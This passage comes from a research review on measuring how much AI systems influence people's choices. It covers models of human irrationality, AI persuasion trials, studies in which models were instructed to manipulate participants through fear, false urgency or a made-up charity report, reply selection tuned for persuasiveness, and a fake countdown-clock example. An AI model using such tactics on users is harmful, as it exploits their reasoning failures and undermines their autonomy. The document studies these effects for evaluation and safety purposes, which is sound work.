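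The sensible theory is probably longer than the reflex account, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the theory would have to include the size of both effects. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. Their argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible theory has the shortest code.

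People still judge each other's motives constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set would let an algorithm infer the rest from data.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting as if he holds that pair, but Alice stays in. Her choice is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If researchers could inspect her reasoning, they could see whether she calculated the odds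 or judged Bob's confidence. They would first need to know what each part of that reasoning stood for, which is hard to establish in a human brain.

Response times are easier to collect. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed data from visual comparisons and found that response times carried information that single choices did not about how much the items differed. Using response times requires a further assumption about how they relate to the size of a difference, but researchers can check this assumption when they know the true difference, as they do in perception experiments.

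### The cost of assuming the wrong bias

Most methods for inferring what people want assume perfect or Boltzmann rationality. Several studies have examined what happens when that assumption is false, but they measure errors in the inferred preferences rather than in an influence score.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including Boltzmann noise, short-sightedness, over-optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulations because nobody knows the true preferences of real people, and inferring them would require the assumptions being tested. In their main experiment, simulated people moved through 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. A program used up to 30 of a simulated person's actions to calculate the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions.

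When the program assumed Boltzmann rationality but the person had a systematic bias, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength. It also did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another than when it assumed Boltzmann rationality.

In one of their examples, a short-sighted person on a grid heads for a nearby reward because a second one is too many steps away for them to consider. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger. An evaluator who made the same mistake would expect an AI to attract this person by increasing the distant reward, but the increase would have no effect.

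Irrational behaviour can also reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour, if the model of their irrationality is correct. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, and a program tried to infer which of four possible reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead drove in much the same way under all four, so the program still gave the true one a probability of about 25 per cent. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, behaviour varied more with the reward, and the program's accuracy was equivalent to giving the true one a probability of 50 per cent. Similarly, a perfectly rational person's choice between two options shows which one they prefer but not by how much, whereas how often a Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option shows both.

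### How accurate the model has to be

Any model of people will contain errors, so *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a mostly accurate one is good enough for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring goals from actions. The answer depends on the kind of error and on how one measures the damage.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a program that has unlimited data but the wrong model of how a person chooses actions. They first ask whether the reward function it infers has the same best actions as the true one. If the program assumes perfect rationality, any error in that assumption can make the inferred function fail this test. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, the inferred function passes as long as, in every situation, the best action is the person's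 most likely choice and every other action has some chance of being chosen.

The second, stricter test requires the inferred reward function to rank all possible plans of action correctly. The Boltzmann model passes this test if its only error is a wrong β. Neither model passes even the first test if it is wrong about the person's discount rate (how much less they value later rewards) or about what their actions lead to.

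These tests require exact agreement, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount rate to lead to nearly correct conclusions. In a 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they replaced the tests with a distance between reward functions that is at most 1, and is zero when the two functions rank all plans in the same order. They concluded that very mild errors in a model can still cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

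Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although their first theorem shows that inference can fail badly. When actions come from a continuous range, then for any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose preferences are very different from those the program infers. This person has a strong bias towards tiny intervals around the observed actions, which barely changes their overall behaviour but affects all the data the program sees. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

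Their second theorem gives a limit on the error under more ordinary conditions:

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference between real and assumed behaviour

The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. The condition can fail in very simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where moving up is best if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues do not show whether the condition usually holds. They also object to the measure of error, because two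 reward functions can be numerically close but rank plans in opposite orders.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether better models lead to better inferences. They used three small grids and Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. With simulated biases, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed behaviour came closer to the real behaviour. In a test with human data, ten people played Lunar Lander and tended to misjudge gravity, crashing before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that assumed a near-optimal pilot therefore made errors when inferring where they were trying to land, and these errors shrank as Hong and colleagues mixed in more of a model trained to imitate the players.

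This evidence is encouraging but limited. Mixing in the imitation model brings every part of the assumed behaviour closer to the truth at once. Researchers usually improve a model of people by correcting one bias and leaving others in place, and the experiment does not show that each such correction would help.

### Mistakes that people repeat

The Boltzmann rule treats every decision as independent, so a person's past mistakes do not help to predict their next decision. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who has walked to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is better. If the value of each route is already known, the Boltzmann rule still predicts route B for the fifth day.

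Their alternative applies the same exponential formula to whole policies, meaning complete rules for what to do in each situation:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

In this model, a person draws a policy once and keeps it. Each action is then evidence of which policy the person has, so after four days on route A, the model predicts that the person will take route A on the fifth day.

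Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The models were given the goal of the game and predicted each player's next action. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann rule predicted no better than random guessing. The new model predicted almost as well as one trained to imitate other people's games, although it had learned about each player from less than three minutes of play.

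The logit rule did better in the airport security games, but only at predicting what share of a group would make each choice. An assistant that deals with the same user every day needs to predict what that person will do next.

Because this study tested predictions of behaviour, its lesson applies directly to influence scores. Suppose a navigation app recommends route A on the fifth day and the person takes it. An evaluator who uses the Boltzmann rule for the baseline would have expected route B, and would conclude that the app had a large influence. It had almost none, because the person was going to take route A anyway. The app is like Dahl's chameleon, the senator who votes with the side that is about to win. If the app instead recommends route B and the person switches, the same evaluator would report little influence, even though the person gave up a habit to follow the recommendation.

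### Differences that people do not notice

If people choose two options about equally often, the Boltzmann rule implies that the options are almost equally good. Xing points out that one may be much better in a way that is hard to see. An AI's answer might be fluent but subtly misleading, for example. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

default tendency + attention × true difference in value

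and attention can vary from one comparison to the next. Choices alone cannot separate the three quantities on the right.

Unequal attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and people easily see the difference between B and C but hardly notice the others. They prefer A to B 55 per cent of the time, A to C 55 per cent of the time, and B to C 73 per cent of the time. The majority is right in every comparison. But with 100 votes on each pair, B gets 118 votes in total and A gets 110, so the best-fitting Boltzmann model ranks B above A. It then predicts that people would choose B over A 53 per cent of the time, when the real figure is 45 per cent. (These numbers are invented, but Xing proves that such reversals can happen.)

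Xing also studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes contained cycles too large to be sampling noise, so no single score for each model could reproduce them. Unequal attention would cause such cycles, but so could differences in what voters care about.

An AI assistant can influence choices by pointing out a difference that people have missed. Suppose one product is 3 units better than another, but people give the difference so little attention that they choose the better product only 57 per cent of the time. An assistant that raised their attention from 0.1 to 1 would increase this to 95 per cent. An evaluator who fitted the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 to the original choices would infer a difference of only 0.3 units, and would predict no influence because the assistant has not changed either product.

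### What carries over to influence scores

Whether these problems affect an influence score depends on the score and on whether the evaluator has observed people's responses to the AI. Dahl's difference, channel capacity and the AI's payoff gain all depend on what people do, whatever their reasons. If a trial has measured people's choices with and without the AI's message, the evaluator does not need to know what they want. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, makes a similar point: if two theories always make the same predictions, either can be used to predict behaviour. The commuter who loves the train and the one who hates it but always acts against his own wishes respond identically to everything an AI does, so these three scores are the same for both.

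Small errors in predicted behaviour cannot cause large errors in Dahl's score either, because

error in the score ≤ error in P(choice | the AI's action) + error in P(choice | baseline)

If each probability is within 0.05 of the truth, the score is within 0.10. So Hong and colleagues' worst case, where a tiny error about behaviour produces a huge error about preferences, can't occur here. But the evaluator's model has to be accurate in the situation the AI creates, and a model that is accurate on average in familiar situations may not be. An AI that tries many messages to find the most effective may end up using one whose effect the evaluator's model predicts badly.

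Retained power is different because it depends on what the person would do if they had other goals. Consider someone who can press any of four buttons, each with a different outcome, and who always presses the first. If they want the first outcome and would press another button to get another outcome, they have 2 bits of retained power. If they press the first button by reflex, they could reach only one of the four possible goals, which gives 0 bits. If they always act against their own wishes, they could reach none, which gives minus infinity. All three explanations fit the same behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies in full to retained power. One way to make progress would be to ask the person to produce the third outcome and assume they would then want it.

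Preferences also matter when an evaluator has to predict how a person would respond to something the AI has not yet done. The evaluator uses past choices to estimate how much the person values each option, then works out how those values would change. Several of the results on inferred preferences apply to such predictions, but the reassuring one about the Boltzmann model does not. The commuter who picks at random on 54 per cent of days meets Skalse and Abate's condition, since he usually takes the better option and sometimes the other. A program that assumed Boltzmann rationality would correctly infer that he prefers the train, but it would predict an influence of 0.18 for the small improvement to the bus, when the true figure is 0.

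A wrong β can distort an influence score if the evaluator measures the AI's push in separate units, even though it doesn't change the ranking of options. Suppose the commuter really has β = 5 and prefers the train by 0.2 units, but the evaluator assumes β = 1 and infers a preference of 1 unit. A discount worth 0.1 units would raise the bus's share by 0.11, but the evaluator would predict a rise of only 0.02.

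The effect of a wrong discount rate depends on what the AI changes. Suppose a Boltzmann shopper with β = 1 is equally likely to choose a product worth 1 unit today or a better one that arrives in ten days. The shopper values rewards 10 per cent less for each day of delay, so the better product must be worth 2.87 units on arrival. An evaluator who assumes a discount of 1 per cent a day infers that it is worth only 1.11. If the AI doubles the value of the later product, its share rises from 50 to 73 per cent under either discount rate. If the AI instead halves the wait, the share rises to 67 per cent, an influence of 0.17, but the evaluator predicts 51 per cent and would report 0.01.

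It is also hard to infer how strongly people prefer one action to another while they are still learning to use an assistant. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who knows only that the learner has no regret, meaning that in the long run the learner does about as well on average as the best fixed rule would have. In general, the learner's behaviour then reveals only which action they prefer in each situation. An influence score also needs the strength of that preference, which determines how large a push would change the choice. If the observer can assume that the learner's behaviour is roughly Boltzmann, the paper bounds the error in the inferred reward, and the bound depends on how often the learner has visited each situation.

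### Ranges and worst cases

Choices rarely identify one model, so an evaluator can report the scores that several plausible models give. For the commuter, the two models in the opening table give a range of 0 to 0.18 for the small bus improvement and 0.46 to 0.72 for the large one.

A more cautious evaluator could drop the list of models and assume only that the commuter chooses solely by the gap in value, treats the bus and the train alike, and never becomes less likely to choose an option when it improves. When the train leads by 1 unit, the bus's share is 27 per cent. If the train leads by 0.2, the bus's share must be between 27 and 50 per cent, so the influence is between 0 and 0.23. If the bus leads by 5, its share must be between 73 and 100 per cent, so the influence is between 0.46 and 0.73. These worst-case ranges are hardly wider than those from the two models.

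The range also shows which measurement would be most useful. If a trial found that the bus's share is 38 per cent when the train leads by 0.5, the range for the small improvement would shrink from 0–0.23 to 0.11–0.23. In the recommendation game, the score depends mainly on whether people expect honest advice, so asking users whether they think the AI earns a commission might narrow the range more than a better estimate of λ would.

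Such a range is not a confidence interval, because every model on the list could be wrong in the same way, for example by not allowing for habit. No single response model always gives the worst case, as de Clippel and Zhang showed for persuasion. Which end of the range matters depends on the purpose. An evaluator looking for dangerous influence should focus on the highest plausible score, but one who wants to show that people keep control of their affairs should report the lowest plausible retained power.

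An AI that plans around people can also plan for the worst case, like a sender who gives slightly stronger evidence than the receiver should need. In the earlier menu example, the person lost at least 1.5 bits of retained power when the AI chose the menu for the wrong β. An AI that was unsure whether β was 1 or 3 could instead offer six options, and the person would lose only about 0.5 bits compared with the best menu, whichever value was right.

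### Separate estimates for separate groups

In the perceptual data, Xing found that some people's choices followed the true difference about six times as sharply as others'. Suppose half of all commuters have β = 0.5 and half have β = 3, and an AI cuts the train's lead from 1 to 0.2. The influence is 0.10 on the noisier commuters and 0.31 on the others, an average of 0.20. An evaluator who fitted a single β to everyone would estimate it at 1.31 and predict an influence of 0.22. That is close to the true average but does not show the threefold difference between the groups.

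Separate estimates need more data, especially for the noisiest people. According to Xing, the number of choices needed to tell which of two options someone prefers is proportional to 1/β² when the options differ little in value. The noisier commuters would therefore have to make about 36 times as many choices as the others for conclusions about them to be equally reliable.

β can also vary with the task. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), earlier researchers let it depend on the person giving feedback, the type of feedback or the difficulty of the question. The paper itself treats bias as something that depends on the context and on the particular response a person is judging.

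*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies the same idea to attention. A robot first watches people demonstrate a task, then asks for further demonstrations aimed at something they may have overlooked. The method assumes people want the same thing both times, but uses separate rationality parameters for the two sets of demonstrations because people were paying attention to different things. These parameters were chosen using simulated feedback, so they offer little evidence about how much real people's attention changes.

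An evaluator could adapt this method by estimating one set of values for each group of users, with a separate β for choices made with and without the AI's help. This would show whether the AI makes people choose more carefully, provided that it has not changed what they want. Choices alone cannot confirm that their wants are unchanged, so the evaluator would also need evidence such as response times or what users say they want when the AI is not involved.

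## Trials with people and simulated people

A randomised trial can measure an AI's influence without a response model. Suppose a phone warranty costs €30, one phone in ten needs a repair, and buyers think a repair costs €200. An AI sales assistant tells 1,000 randomly chosen buyers that it costs €260, and another 1,000 buyers hear nothing about repairs. If 400 of the buyers who hear the claim take the warranty and 270 of the others do, Dahl's difference is 0.40 − 0.27 = 0.13, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.17. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so each group shows what the other would have done. (The figures are invented.)

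Opposite responses can partly cancel out in this average, as with the believers and inverters before D-Day. The claim may have persuaded more than 13 per cent of buyers to take the warranty and discouraged others from taking it.

To predict what would happen if the assistant claimed €320, the evaluator again needs a response model. The Boltzmann rule with β = 0.1 per euro fits both groups in the trial and predicts that 55 per cent would buy after the higher claim, an influence of 0.28. But the extra buyers in the trial might be people who take a warranty whenever an assistant mentions an expensive repair, whatever the figure. In that case the influence would stay at 0.13. The same problem arises when an evaluator uses a trial to predict the effect of an untested AI, or the effect of years of use from a ten-minute trial.

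### Nine minutes of political argument

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They instructed 19 language models to argue, in conversation, for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the average final rating minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive of the unmodified models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, had an effect of 11.8 points.

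This subtraction uses no theory of the person, but its result is in rating points, not choices. Suppose people sign a petition once their agreement passes 70. A 10-point increase then changes the decision of someone who started at 65, but not of someone who started at 55 or 75. To predict signatures from the average shift, an evaluator needs to know how people's ratings are spread out and how ratings turn into actions.

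Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of models that did not exist yet. A straight line through their results implies that each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model adds 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different later training differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of an untested model's effect.

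The choice of strategy mattered too. In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts, most of them based on a theory of persuasion. A prompt to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction. So did deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. A trial of only those two strategies would have underestimated how persuasive the models could be. A trial gives a lower limit on what an AI could achieve, because a better strategy may exist.

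To find better strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 further conversations to train a model that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. The AI then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, but raised the effect of more heavily trained commercial models by only 0.6 points on average. The predictor is a response model that learned from data how people react and assumes no particular degree of rationality.

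Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. At least two models of how people respond would fit these results. People may update sensibly on each claim but wrongly assume that the AI is honest, or they may be impressed by a long list of facts. A warning that the AI was told to persuade them should greatly affect the first kind of person and perhaps have little effect on the second. The trial measures the combined effect across whatever mixture of people took part.

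A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. That is the effect of one conversation, but people who use an assistant regularly may have many. If each conversation moves someone 10 points, the person has one a month, and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survives from one month to the next, the total levels off at about 17 points. It would be lower if people tired of the arguments, and higher if they came to trust the assistant more. Choosing between these possibilities requires a model of how people learn from experience with an AI.

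### Small stakes and other baselines

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured how Gemini 3 Pro affected the opinions and actions of 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants learned about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the rest read a set of cards. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or investing a bonus of about one dollar.

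On public policy, both versions of the AI changed more people's beliefs than the cards did and persuaded more people to agree to sign a petition. In the investment task, both versions led more people to change sides and to invest their bonus than the cards did. But on health, the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened fewer people's existing preferences than the cards did.

That last result would give the AI a negative influence score, but only relative to the cards, which were also one-sided attempts at persuasion. Compared with silence, the score could have been positive, so the result does not show that the AI put people off the supplement it favoured. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also uses a persuasive baseline, a human expert, so an AI that scored zero would be as persuasive as the expert.

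Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an action are the probability that someone takes it divided by the probability that they do not, and an odds ratio of 2 means the AI doubles those odds. If half the people would act without the AI, doubling the odds raises the share to 67 per cent, an influence of 0.17. If only 2 per cent would act without the AI, doubling the odds raises the share to about 4 per cent, an influence of 0.02.

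An odds ratio from a trial describes the people in it without assuming any response model. But applying that ratio to people with a different baseline amounts to using the Boltzmann rule, under which a push worth δ multiplies the odds between two options by exp(βδ), whatever the odds were before. An evaluator who does this is assuming that both groups follow the rule with the same β.

The trial gives some reason to doubt such transfers. Results in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The stakes were also low, because it would be unethical to cause participants serious harm. If people choose more carefully when more is at stake, the same conversation could have less influence on a decision about their savings.

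Checking an AI's messages for manipulative tactics is no substitute for measuring people's responses. On public policy, 30.3 per cent of the replies from the model with manipulative instructions contained at least one tactic on the researchers' list, compared with 8.8 per cent for the other model. Yet the two models did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced.

### An adversary that practised on a model

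In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a model of how people respond, found the strategy that worked best against it, and tested that strategy on people. In one of their three experiments, a player repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, a computer program decided whether each square would give a reward. The program was meant to make the player choose one particular square as often as possible, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each.

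Dezfouli and colleagues trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. The network learned to predict each choice from the player's earlier choices and rewards. Its last step is the Boltzmann formula, but it learns the formula's inputs from the data, so it can capture habits and other patterns that a fixed theory would leave out. A second program played against the network many times and learned when to place the rewards. It tended to reward the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to see them.

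The program got 157 new people to choose the target square 70 per cent of the time. Measured against an even split, its influence was 0.20. Dezfouli and colleagues took this baseline from the equal number of rewards, not from a control group, so a natural preference for one side could affect the score. In another experiment, a game of social exchange, they used the same method for a benign purpose, training a program to bring about a fair outcome.

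The network had predicted that people would choose the target 76.4 per cent of the time, an influence of 0.26. An evaluator who relied on this prediction would have overstated the real influence by about a third. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from those who supplied the training data. The program may also have exploited the network's mistakes, because it searched for whatever worked against the network. A response model can thus produce an effective strategy and still be wrong about how effective that strategy will be.

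### What firms can measure

Firms that run search engines or recommendation systems can hold trials with their own users. Performative power is a measure designed for this setting. It is the largest average change in users' behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

performative power = the maximum, over the changes the firm could make, of the average distance between each user's behaviour with and without the change

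Suppose a search engine moves a result down the page for a random half of its users, and this lowers the share who click on it from 30 to 20 per cent. If the distance is 1 when the change alters whether a user clicks and 0 otherwise, the firm's performative power over these clicks is at least 0.10. The power could be higher because some users may have started clicking while others stopped, and because another change to the page might have had a larger effect.

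These interventions reach long-standing users in their ordinary surroundings, which a nine-minute experiment cannot do. Outsiders can sometimes use them too, for example by comparing clicks before and after a redesign, though other things may have changed at the same time. Estimating the effect of changes the firm has made requires no theory of how users think. But the definition uses the maximum over everything the firm could do, so finding the full value requires either many more trials or a model of how users respond.

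### Language models in place of people

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and ethics limits what they can test. Some evaluators therefore replace the person with a language model and measure how much another AI can influence it. The language model serves as the response model, although nobody has written down its rule for making choices.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) compared language models with people on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value. For people's real choices, the correlation was 0.48. When GPT-4o was asked to make the choice itself, the correlation was 0.90. When asked what monkeys would choose, it gave answers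 that were less rational and closer to what people do.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier but still did not match people well. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities completely. Making a stand-in less rational is therefore not enough to make it behave like a person, because its mistakes may differ from people's.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to infer a person's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. An evaluator who reads a conversation with a simulated person may therefore find it convincingly human, even though a real person would have chosen differently.

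These models date from 2024, but the problem persists in later ones. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a range of language models experiments designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but often answered rationally in tasks about beliefs. A model that stands in for a person could therefore imitate human preferences realistically and still be a poor test of an AI that works by changing what people believe.

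How far ahead a simulated person reasons depends on the language model and its instructions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that predicted how the employee would react. GPT-4.1 earned much less than people did, but it earned about as much when it had to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted better than people did to opponents that reasoned to different depths.

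In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested four models on up to ten steps of reasoning, while people reach about four at most. The models were accurate when they received a description of how their opponent reasoned, but much less accurate when they had to infer it from 30 past moves. An evaluator who describes an assistant's motives to a simulated user may therefore make that user more suspicious than any real one. Without the description, the simulated user could miss what the assistant is doing.

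Simulated people can also be too uniform. In *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026), GPT-4o played the 11–20 money game 1,000 times and asked for 19 in 87 per cent of runs, compared with 12 per cent of the students in the original experiment. In the game's equilibrium, perfectly rational players would ask for 19 only 10 per cent of the time. But for measuring influence, a uniform population has much the same drawback as a perfectly rational one, because almost everyone switches at the same point and the score tends to be close to 0 or 1.

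### When the stand-in is too rational

The warranty example shows how such a stand-in can distort a score in either direction. A buyer who expects a repair to cost €260 should value the warranty at €26, less than its price, while one who expects a €320 repair should value it at €32, more than its price. In the table, the noisy buyers have β = 0.1 per euro and believe the assistant, while the stand-ins always take the option with the higher expected value.

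| Assistant's claim about repairs | Influence on noisy buyers | On a stand-in that believes the claim | On a stand-in that ignores sales claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| €260 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| €320 | 0.28 | 1 | 0 |

If a rational stand-in believes the assistant, the trial hides the influence of the smaller claim and exaggerates that of the larger one, as with the two bus discounts. If the stand-in instead considers the assistant's motives and ignores what it hears, the trial hides the influence of both claims. An evaluator who knows only that the stand-in is "rational" therefore cannot tell whether the trial understates or exaggerates the assistant's influence.

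In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) directly tested how assumptions about the person change an AI's score, which is rare. They instructed language models to update their beliefs by different rules, including Bayes' rule and those of the conservative and overreacting judges. Other models then tried to manipulate these simulated people in two games. In one, a con artist tries to get money from someone who has $100. In the other, a manipulator tries to get someone to say a secret codeword.

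Claude Sonnet 4 had little success against simulated people who followed Bayes' rule, but did much better against other kinds, especially those who gave too much or too little weight to the evidence or to their prior beliefs. Someone who tested it only on the Bayesian kind would have concluded that it posed little risk. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B did well against every kind, so the choice of simulated person mattered less for them. The score can therefore depend on which kind is used, but these games can't establish which score is right because no real people took part.

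The printed conversations also show that telling a model to follow Bayes' rule does not make it perfectly rational. In one, a con artist made up a charity report and an offer to match donations. The supposedly Bayesian target treated these claims as credible evidence and gave $20, then raised the donation to $30. Bayes' rule requires an assumption about how likely a con artist is to make such claims when they are false, and the target seems to have assumed this was unlikely.

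In one conversation from the codeword game, the target worked out that the word was probably "suede" and then said it deliberately, because it had concluded that its goal was to say the codeword. This counts as successful manipulation under the game's rules, although a person trying to avoid the word would not have said it. An evaluator should therefore check a simulated person's goals as well as how it reasons.

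Replacing real participants with simulated ones can also change how the AI behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues generated conversations with simulated participants, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real ones, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently. An influence score can therefore be wrong because the AI's messages differ, as well as because simulated participants respond to them differently than people would.

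### Giving the stand-in a rule

One remedy is to specify how the simulated person should reason and check that it does. Cheng and colleagues built a test from the records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A language model played the role of the court, received the evidence in three rounds and stated its belief in the defendant's guilt. Large models could broadly follow the rules they were given for updating their beliefs, but small ones often could not. Even when the models were instructed to use Bayes' rule, their verdicts depended on the order of the evidence, which should make no difference.

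Cheng and colleagues then trained three small models to follow the rules. After each case, the reward was

reward = 1 − |the model's belief − the belief that the rule gives|

The researchers then tested the models on three kinds of biased updating. Many of the bias strengths in this test fell within the training ranges, although the researchers describe them as out of distribution, meaning unlike those in training. The average error fell by 26.5 per cent, from about 0.26 to 0.19. That is still larger than some differences an evaluator might want to study, such as the gap of 0.1 between the rational judge's belief (0.5) and the halfway judge's (0.4) after the prosecutor's "guilty" report. The error also measures only how well a model follows its assigned rule, which may not describe real people.

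To see whether explicit rules help predict people, Cheng and colleagues estimated the biases and conviction threshold that best fitted the verdicts in each court session. Most of the models they tried matched more verdicts when given these numbers than when given a description of the judge's character. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, matched 80 per cent with the numbers and 71 per cent with the description. But the numbers came from the same sessions the models were tested on, so this was an easier test than predicting a new judge's decisions.

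The choice of stand-in also matters when an evaluator trains an AI to measure how persuasive it could become. Cheng and colleagues trained small models as prosecutors, some against Bayesian courts only and others against a mixture of courts. In a varied set of simulated courts, the models with mixed training produced 2.5 to 12 per cent more belief change. When the courts' biases followed the estimates from the Old Bailey, mixed training led to about 70 per cent more belief change for two of the models and slightly less for the third. An evaluator who trains an AI only against rational stand-ins can therefore underestimate its potential influence.

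Manning and Horton corrected the lack of variety in GPT-4o's answers by creating a population of simulated players. They wrote ten prompts, most of which described people who reason a certain number of steps ahead, and chose the mixture that best fit the original data from the 11–20 game. This mixture also predicted human choices in two variants of the game much better than the unmodified model did. Prompts that told the model always to pick a particular number could match the original data perfectly, but failed on the variants. A good match in one situation is therefore weak evidence that simulated people will respond as real people would when an AI does something new.

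For a stronger test, Manning and Horton defined a set of 883,320 new games and drew 1,500 of them at random for 4,500 people to play. On average, their simulated players assigned about 1.5 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the unmodified model did, and predicted those choices better than the cognitive hierarchy model. Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to the whole set, including games that nobody played.

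An evaluator of AI influence could use the same design. The evaluator would collect messages that an assistant might send, have people respond to a random sample of them, and include a control group. The evaluator could then use the difference between the measured and simulated influence to judge how far to trust the simulated people on the remaining messages. This judgment would not apply to an assistant that searches the whole set for its most effective message, because the simulation's errors could be much larger for that message than on average.

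## How the assumed person decides what counts as manipulation

Even an accurate influence score does not show whether an AI manipulated anyone. A true warning about a product and a lie about it can change the same number of purchases and get the same score. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a definition of manipulation, and many definitions refer to influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its failures. The assumed model of how people respond determines which failures the evaluator can find. A person modeled as perfectly rational has none, and one modeled as erring purely at random has no particular weakness for an AI to exploit.

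### A clock that restarts

Suppose a shopping assistant offers €10 off a pair of headphones and displays a clock counting down from ten minutes. The clock is fake and restarts whenever it reaches zero. Buyers can order at once or spend the evening comparing other headphones first, which is worth €6 to them. If the discount ends in the meantime, they lose €10. With q as the probability that it ends,

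advantage of ordering at once = 10q − 6 euros

The true value of q is 0.1, with or without the clock, so ordering at once is €5 worse than waiting. The figures are invented. The noisy buyers in the table have β = 0.3 per euro.

| Buyer | Orders at once, no clock | Orders at once, with clock | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational, knows the clock means nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfectly rational, assumes clocks are honest (q = 0.9) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
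| Noisy, knows the clock means nothing | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Noisy, knows the clock means nothing, but hurry halves β | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Noisy and biased, acts as if q = 0.8 while a clock is running | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

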